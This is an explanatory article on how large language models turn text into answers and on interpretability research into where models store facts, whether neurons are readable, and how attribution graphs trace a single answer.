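# Why chatbot answers are hard to explain and hard to verify

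## How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and calculates how likely each item in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such a model. The surrounding software gives the model the user's question, runs the calculation repeatedly, and joins the results into a reply. The calculation depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on a vast amount of text. Developers don't choose the weights one by one, and nobody can tell from them why a chatbot gave a particular reply.

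Someone who receives such a reply may want to know why the model gave it and whether to trust it. These questions call for different evidence, though people often treat them as one, and it is possible to answer one without making progress on the other. Following a single answer from start to finish helps show why. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

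### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each one has a number in the model's vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in their tutorial *The Token Not Taken*, put typical vocabularies at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open models, all but the smallest of which use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. Each token also has a vector, a long list of numbers set during training. The model begins by looking up the vector for each token in the text.

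These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, a running state that the network keeps for each position in the text and updates layer by layer. The network in nearly every current chatbot is a transformer, and in the standard version each component reads the running state and adds something to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls this state the only channel between components in different layers and positions. The network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, differ for every text, but its weights stay the same from one question to the next.

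A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. To update a position, the model computes a "query" vector for it, and a "key" and a "value" vector for it and every earlier position. It compares the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. It then converts the results into percentages and uses them as weights to average the values. Hydari and Iqbal give a small example with the text "refund order please", in which the final position takes 30.9 percent of its average from "refund", 44.0 percent from "order" and 25.1 percent from "please" itself. In the Dallas sentence, only attention can carry information about "Dallas" or "capital" to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce the next token. Each layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, each called an attention head.

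The second part of the layer works within one position at a time, and it consists of neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output in a form that is easy to read:

$$\text{output} = \sum_u n_u\, w_u, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot v_u)$$

Here *x* is the running state. Neuron *u* compares it with a fixed pattern *v* and passes the result through a simple function *g*, which typically lets large positive values through and shrinks negative ones toward zero. The output is the neuron's activation, *n*. The neuron then multiplies its fixed vector *w* by *n* and adds the result to the running state. So a neuron that "switches on" adds a large multiple of the same vector it always adds. Some researchers treat the pattern as the key to a memory and the vector as its content, an interpretation that is relevant to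 how models store facts.

Today's models repeat this on a very large scale. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with its weights in July 2026, has 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). About 104 billion of those weights are used for any one token, because the model sends each token through only 16 of 896 specialised subnetworks. Unlike the plain scheme above, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention that takes less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text.

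After the last layer, the model compares the running state at the final position with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each token's score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas", with scores of 5, 3 and 1. The powers of *e* are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by the total gives roughly 87%, 12% and 2%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. Scores of 105, 103 and 101 would give the same percentages, since only the gaps between scores matter. The probabilities always add up to one, however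 poor the candidates are. The 87% is the share "Austin" gets as a continuation of this text, which is not, or not directly, the chance that Austin is the capital of Texas.

### Why the same question can get different answers

The model outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate program, the decoder, uses them to pick a token. Always picking the most probable token tends to make long replies repetitive, so most chatbots sample instead. To sample, the decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. In the example, a number below about 0.867 selects "Austin", one from there to about 0.984 selects "Houston", and anything higher selects "Dallas". Temperature is an adjustable constant that divides all the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Austin" rises to 98%, and at 2 it falls to 67%.

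The decoder adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the whole calculation runs again for the next one. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds, and each round uses all the tokens chosen before it. A different token near the start can therefore change the rest of the reply.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for an obscure fact, the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. We would expect such varied answers if the probability were spread over many dates, with none much more likely than the rest. A question with one strong candidate, like the one about Dallas, should get the same answer nearly every time.

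A chatbot's answers often vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the top token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the company Thinking Machines, traced most of this remaining variation to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, on an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Usually only the last digits change, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that this is enough to swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal. A person who repeats a question may therefore get a different answer because of other users'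 requests.

### Where the weights come from

Almost everything in this calculation depends on the weights, which are set mostly during pretraining. Developers run the network over a very large collection of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. In an example from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a network gives "the" a high probability after "to be or not to". The error is large, so the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make "be" more likely next time. The smaller version of Olmo 3, an open model with about 7 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Pretraining scores only how well the network predicts text, so a common mistake in the text counts as much as a fact, and a guess usually scores better than a blank.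 Anthropic, which built the model that answered "Austin", wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model picks up this way "arrive inscrutable to us".

A network fresh from pretraining continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Later training, called post-training, makes it answer them instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the model further on example responses, then adjusting it toward the better of two candidate responses, and then using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to a reward, such as correctly solving a maths problem. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how one base model branched into two versions, one that follows instructions and one that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model generates that reasoning token by token, just as it generates the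 answer. Post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to pretrain the small version alone. It changes the same weights that pretraining set rather than adding separate rules, which makes side effects hard to foresee. CSET recounts how two post-training processes compounded in April 2026 and left OpenAI's GPT models with a fixation on goblins.

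### What the product adds

The trained network is still only a function from text to probabilities. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) stresses the difference between this "bare-bones" model and the chatbot around it, which matters a good deal when explaining an answer. The product repeatedly samples tokens to build a reply, then alternates between user and reply. It usually puts hidden instructions, the system prompt, before the user's first message. It may run a web search and paste the results into the text (retrieval), or pass a sum to a calculator and paste back the answer. The network receives all of this as more tokens. The product can also filter or rewrite the final output. When DeepSeek released its model R1, users noticed that the chatbot refused to criticise China's ruling party. CSET reports that the refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights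 and ran the network on their own machines, so studying the weights would not have explained them.

### Arithmetic without reasons

Anyone who has the weights and the exact text can recompute every step described so far. Ferrando and colleagues show that, because components add to the running state, a token's final score is a sum of direct contributions from each attention head, each neuron layer and the original vector. An engineer could establish, say, that a middle layer raised the score of "Austin" by 0.8. From that number alone, the engineer couldn't tell whether the layer responded to Texas, to capital cities in general, or to a similar sentence in the training text. The number also excludes the layer's indirect effects through later layers. Examining single neurons may not answer this either, because Lindsey and colleagues report that a typical neuron performs several seemingly unrelated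 functions.

No step in this process marks a statement as true. Shanahan compares two prompts, one about the first person to walk on the Moon and one about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. "Neil Armstrong" is a fact about the world and "the Shire" is a fact about a novel, but the model arrives at both by the same procedure. Kalai and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which activations helped predict whether an answer was accurate, so Shanahan's further claim that the internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth looks too strong. But researchers have to find a pattern that tends to go with accuracy and test it against answers of known quality, because the network has no built-in number that means "true".

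Training optimises a model to predict the next token, but this does not explain how the network makes each prediction. It could be doing anything from repeating a memorised phrase to combining separate facts, and which it is doing is an open question each time. Calling the model "just" a word predictor is therefore a mistake. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) observe in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that the same reasoning would make it "just" a number cruncher, which plainly leaves out too much. Shanahan has since disowned the reductive reading in a 2024 note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, which explains that the original paper was about the careful use of words like "belief".

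### Two jobs

An explanation of an answer has to be faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the answer, and it has to be something a person can understand. These demands pull against each other. A printout of every multiplication behind "Austin" would be perfectly faithful and no use to anyone. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat an explanation of one output as a simpler function *g* that imitates the model *f* on inputs close to the one in question, and the best *g* is the one that makes this sum smallest:

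$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}(f, g) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

The first term grows as *g*'s outputs diverge from the model's, the second grows with the complexity of *g*, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. The definition is useful but a little lenient, because it measures accuracy only by comparing outputs, and two procedures can produce the same outputs in quite different ways. For example, a two-line rule might reproduce every answer the model gives about state capitals and still misdescribe how the model produces them.

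Verifying an answer means checking only whether it is right, which doesn't require access to the network. For the Dallas question, an atlas shows that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This check doesn't show whether the model combined those two facts or repeated a sentence from its training text, because the answer is "Austin" in both cases.

The birthday is hard to check because a little-known person's date of birth may not appear in any reference work and can't be worked out from other facts. Someone who had only the three replies could tell that at least two were wrong, because the dates differ. To learn that all three were wrong, they would have to find a record or ask Kalai.

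## Finding where a model stores a fact, and what it groups together

Language models represent related things by similar vectors, but it is much more doubtful that each fact also has its own place in the network. Researchers who looked for such places have mostly found a less orderly arrangement. A popular account combines the two ideas, holding that a model keeps its knowledge in clusters, with facts about Texas in one group and facts about the Bible in another. If that account were right, we could explain the answer "Austin" mostly by finding the Texas cluster.

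Some of the cluster language comes from summaries of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside these networks. According to a summary on the LessWrong page *i am the golden gate bridge*, Anthropic measured the distance between "neuron clusters" in its model Claude Sonnet and found the Golden Gate Bridge close to other San Francisco and California concepts. "Cluster" is a loose term for the features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extracted from the model. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to something a person can name, and directions can be more or less close to one another.

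### Closeness comes in degrees

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by both lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

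In a small invented example, each vector has three entries, which stand for a connection with Texas, with state capitals and with cities in general. Austin is (2, 2, 1), Dallas is (2, 0, 1) and Sacramento, the capital of California, is (0, 2, 1). For Austin and Dallas, the products of matching entries add up to 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. The vectors' lengths are 3 and about 2.24, so the similarity is 5 divided by their product, 6.71, or about 0.75. The similarity is also about 0.75 for Austin and Sacramento, but only 0.2 for Dallas and Sacramento.

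A rule that puts two cities in the same bin whenever their similarity is above 0.7 can't sort the three cities consistently. Austin has to share a bin with both Dallas and Sacramento, but Dallas and Sacramento aren't similar enough to share one. Clustering software will still produce bins, but they depend on a cut-off or number of groups that a person picked. In a real model, the vectors have thousands of unlabelled entries. A word's vector also changes from layer to layer and from text to text, so a cluster is at best a rough summary of the geometry at one point in the computation.

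### Neurons as memories

Similar vectors alone don't give the model a fact. In the example, Austin's vector is as close to Sacramento's as to Dallas's, so something else has to supply the information that Austin is the capital of Texas. Researchers began looking for that information in the neuron layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each neuron as a memory, with its fixed pattern as the key and the vector it adds as the value. To learn what the keys respond to, the researchers picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 passages in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three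 of those passages.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 10 to statements that someone or something is part of a group, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Neurons in lower layers tended to respond to wording, and those in upper layers to topics. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which fits badly with the idea that each neuron holds one fact.

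The values were harder to interpret. In up to 3.5% of cases in the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value vector scored highest was the one that had followed the neuron's strongest trigger. Chance would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are linked, but for most neurons the two tokens differed.

A layer also draws on many memories at once. Hundreds of neurons per layer were active on a typical text. In at least about 68% of cases, the token to which the layer as a whole gave the highest score was not the top token of any single neuron in it. This can happen because the neurons' scores are added together. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Dallas" and 2 to "Austin", and another adds 3 to "Sacramento" and 2 to "Austin". "Austin" then has the highest total, 4, although neither neuron gave it the highest score.

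### How a fact gets into an answer

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) works through an idealised example, the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There, a neuron layer combines the two names into a feature for the person, which triggers stored associations such as playing basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries the result to "plays", the last position. The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so that information has to come from the model's weights. Beckmann adds that these associations come from training and can be wrong.

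In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested whether real models work this way, using GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by", and the model has to supply the attribute, "Apple".

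Only attention can move information between positions, so the researchers blocked parts of it. When they stopped the last position from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the sentence before information about the subject.

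By that point the model has already added a good deal of information about the subject. The researchers compared the running state at the subject's last token with the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer. Toward the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Early neuron layers added most of this information. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the attribute that matched the relation. Many of these heads had links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so a model doesn't store facts only in its neuron layers.

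The lists of top tokens also show that the grouping hardly resembles a set of bins. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "comics", "armor", "suit" and "Stark", so one vector is linked to a publisher, a kind of book, clothing and a surname at once. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", with nothing to separate facts about him from things that are merely nearby.

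### Tracing and editing a fact

If the model assembles facts at the subject's last token, researchers might be able to find the layer that supplies a particular fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known attempt, causal tracing. Researchers first run the model normally on a prompt, say "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", and save the activations. They run it again with the vectors for "Emmanuel Macron" corrupted, so that the probability of "France" drops. Then they repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring a different part of the saved activations, and record how much of the lost probability returns. If restoring one part makes "France" likely again, that part carries information the model needs to predict it.

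For GPT models, the tracing pointed to neuron layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result in a toy model with only two layers, where the earlier layer scored higher.

The 2022 researchers then tried to change facts at the places they had found. Their method, ROME, treats the second half of a neuron layer as a table that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different kind of network, gives the example of replacing "France" with "England" for Macron. Call the layer's matrix *W*, the activations that Macron's name produces *k*, and the output that would lead to "England" *v*. ROME adds a matrix Δ so that

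$$(W+\Delta)\,k \approx v$$

The simplest matrix that does this is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

For any other key *k′*, this edit changes the layer's output by *v* − *Wk* multiplied by (*k*·*k′*)/(*k*·*k*). The more another subject's key overlaps with Macron's, the more its output changes. The output stays the same for a key at right angles to Macron's and gets half the change for one that is half aligned. ROME's actual formula accounts for the keys that the layer usually receives, which limits these changes to other subjects.

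Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, the same places the tracing had identified. The 2022 researchers took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stored facts. Their method was also far more selective than ordinary retraining. Retraining GPT-J on the new facts always produced the new answers, but it left the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, where the answers should have stayed the same.

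*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports stricter tests of ROME. One edit makes GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". If the edit had changed what the model knows about Canada, the change should carry over to sentences that reverse the relation or use synonyms. ROME scored much lower on tests of such sentences. The researchers also used ROME to edit grammar, replacing "are" with "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". They concluded that the edits change an association between particular tokens rather than a piece of knowledge.

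### More than one route to the same fact

Another problem with the link between tracing and editing is that edits often work best in places other than the ones tracing identifies, as Peter Hase and others found in 2023. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested which layers a model needs to get from a name to a fact, using 2,000 prompts for each of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

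One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The researchers copied the running state for Merkel's name from one layer into all the layers above it, so that later layers could not add to it. The earliest layer they could copy from and still get "German" marks the point where the information is complete. On average, this came after about 5 of Llama's 32 layers and 8 of Qwen's 36.

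They then looked for layers below that point that could be skipped without changing the answer. To skip a layer, they filled it with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates, for whom the model would output "English". Jumping from the starting vector straight to layer 5 produced "English", so this skip had removed something necessary. Jumping to layer 4 preserved "German", and the next jump went from there to layer 8. Repeating this gave a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed without losing the answer.

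The paths averaged about 6 steps in Llama and 8 in Qwen, counting the starting vector as one. A third of Llama's paths and more than three-quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. So most facts depended on more than one layer, and those layers were often not adjacent. This would explain the trouble with editing, because a change at any necessary step can alter the answer, whether or not the fact is stored there.

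When the researchers allowed paths to end in later layers, they also found a working alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ran deeper into the network. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also gave the right answer.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores facts across many layers, and call the older picture "simplistic and misleading". Their experiments support the criticism of the older picture better than the claim about storage. A layer can be necessary because it holds part of the fact or because it converts the running state into a form that a later layer can use, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers also say it is unclear whether the model uses the spare routes when nobody interferes with it. But they tried only some of the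 possible combinations, so there may be more routes than they found.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A layer is a coarse unit, with thousands of neurons in it. For several years most researchers considered it close to hopeless to work out what individual neurons do, because neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron would respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an early image model called InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

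The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having unrelated features share neurons. *The Story So Far*, a primer from September 2026, gives a simple example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who watches only neuron 1 sees it fire for both cats and chairs, and cannot make sense of the pattern.

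*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes fitting five concepts into two neurons. One way to do this is to treat the two activations as coordinates on a flat surface and give the concepts five directions, 72 degrees apart. If only "dog" is on, the reading is 1 along the "dog" direction and about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction, which is small enough to ignore. The scheme breaks down when two concepts occur together. If "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and those two are both on, each has a reading of only about 0.19, while "apple", which isn't there, has a reading of 0.62.

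Overlap therefore does little harm only when the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. Size also helps a great deal. With several thousand neurons, two directions picked at random usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the network can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. The same article mentions a toy network that Anthropic trained to keep track of 400 features with 30 neurons.

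However, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, even though superposition implies them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, on this point. If a network stored two features along the diagonals of two neurons' activation space, both neurons would respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Still, much of the field took superposition as its working assumption. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a longer list of features, and studied those features instead of neurons.

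### The case that neurons are readable after all

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata had helped to spread the older view. On a second look, the cat-and-car neuron seemed to detect V shapes. It also responds to V-shaped flames, foxes' faces and pool tables, and rounded shapes lower its activation.

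Cammarata calls the general pattern "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops during training, it starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture to someone who saw it only at the end of training.

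The two explanations predict different things when a network runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it should use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones used broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is decent evidence against superposition as the main explanation in image models of that type. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to cover far more subjects.

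The essay's main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In many recent models, each neuron makes two comparisons and multiplies the results, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's vector instead of adding it. The audit counts these two sides, or "poles", separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

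Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested neurons more systematically in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised subnetworks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on neurons firing strongly. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined, and then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because it compared passages where the neuron fired with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing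 strong activations could repair. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers say that some really are polysemantic.

Support also came from outside Goodfire. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had already reached the conclusion in its title. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control one behaviour they studied, and that small sets of neurons handled the step from a city to its state, as in the Dallas question.

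Most earlier work described neurons by the text that makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what a neuron contributes to the output, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

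One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the change matters. It fires when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and again when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a clear case of polysemanticity, since computer security and the New Testament have little in common. But both times it pushes the model toward the token "John". An automated description based on the neuron's activations did not mention John.

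Shone and Dunlap also tested whole facts by switching neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron helps show how this can happen. It takes part in at least two facts but can't be the whole of either, because it pushes the model toward "John" in response to two quite different questions.

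### What the percentages measure

Cammarata's 90% drew attention partly because, in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers studied different models and counted different things. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that neurons went from almost unreadable to almost fully readable in three years.

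| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that met the OpenAI project's most generous test of automated explanations |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL, 2026, random sample of 500 | Neurons with one main meaning, according to Cammarata |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, allowing for related offshoots |
| About 1% or less | Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Sampled cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once |

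The GPT-2 XL figures that Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports are the fairest comparison because they describe the same model, but the test changed. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then had to predict the neuron's activations from it, so a poor explanation lowered the neuron's score. In 2026, Cammarata used much better AI tools and judged whether each neuron had one main meaning. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore partly reflects better tools and partly an easier test.

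Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends heavily on judgement. For instance, the Titanic neuron fires strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so counting the weak activations gives it more meanings, though related ones. Nanda thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports Nanda's view that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is partly about words, because anyone who looks hard enough can find some link between cats' faces and cars. Wording matters less when a proposed meaning has to predict new cases, as the V shape does with flames and pool tables. Goodfire's tests of its written descriptions are a step towards requiring such predictions.

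Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does is easier than guaranteeing that nothing is missing, which would be true even if the 90% were exactly right. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a dangerous plan, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Separate descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal this danger.

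*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on for each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in prediction error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which is consistent with Goodfire's account. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

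### What this leaves for an explanation

If the 2026 work holds up, someone who looks inside a model to find out why it answered "Austin" can expect to find neurons with recognisable functions, some related to Texas and others to capitals. That is a real improvement on the situation in 2023. They should not expect to find the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas in any single neuron, because many neurons contribute to a fact and each of them may also contribute to others.

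This matters to anyone who wants to remove a fact from a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the network, so a model that stops giving an answer may still contain the knowledge behind it.

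A single answer involves too many readable neurons to list as an explanation. At the rate measured for the largest Gemma 3 model, a one-token answer would come with about 286,000 descriptions, and a person could understand every one of them without understanding the answer. A usable explanation has to identify the few contributions that determined that answer and show how they affected each other. To do this, researchers draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one output.

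## Tracing one answer through the network and back to its training text

Researchers use attribution graphs to trace the answer "Austin" through the network, from the question to the output, and search the training text for the documents that most affected the answer. The Dallas question is a good place to start because its attribution graph is simple enough to describe in words.

### A readable stand-in for the network

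An attribution graph needs units that a person can label. When researchers developed the method, most of them thought superposition made neurons unsuitable, so they trained extra networks to produce better units. The simplest of these, the sparse autoencoder, takes the activations *x* from one place in the model, converts them into a much longer list of feature values *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from the list. Leaving out some constants, it computes

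$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

Here *g* sets most of the feature values to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *x* accurately and penalises it for switching on many features, so it learns to represent each text with a few features from its long list. These features often match concepts, such as a city or a programming error. But training doesn't reward features for matching concepts people can name, and some features don't match any.

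A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but it doesn't show how the model got from one point to the next. A transcoder learns to predict a neuron layer's output from its input, again using only a few features at a time, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the running state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. Models often strengthen the same concept over several consecutive layers, and this design can merge the repeated steps into one feature. In tests on a small 18-layer model, it shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

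Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The first part measures how far the predicted output of each layer, *ŷ*, is from the real one, *y*. The second part is the penalty for active features, where *a* is a feature's activation and *W* is the set of vectors it adds. Tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point the penalty for a feature stays about the same however strongly it fires. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

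The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active on each token. Its reconstruction error, adjusted for the size of the activations, was 21.7%.

Putting the transcoder in place of all the neuron layers gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement for the 18-layer model on texts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. The two models gave the highest probability to the same token about half the time. That is impressive for such a drastic substitution, but not good enough to explain a particular answer.

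For each question, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the question and copy its attention patterns, the percentages that determine how much each position takes from the others. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real output. The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same result as the original on that question, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything.

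### Drawing, pruning and testing the graph

The graph has a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output token. An arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributed to the second:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Each arrow's value is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activation of the source feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to the number that determines whether it switches on. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term 0.3, the total is 3.5, and more than half of it comes from "Texas".

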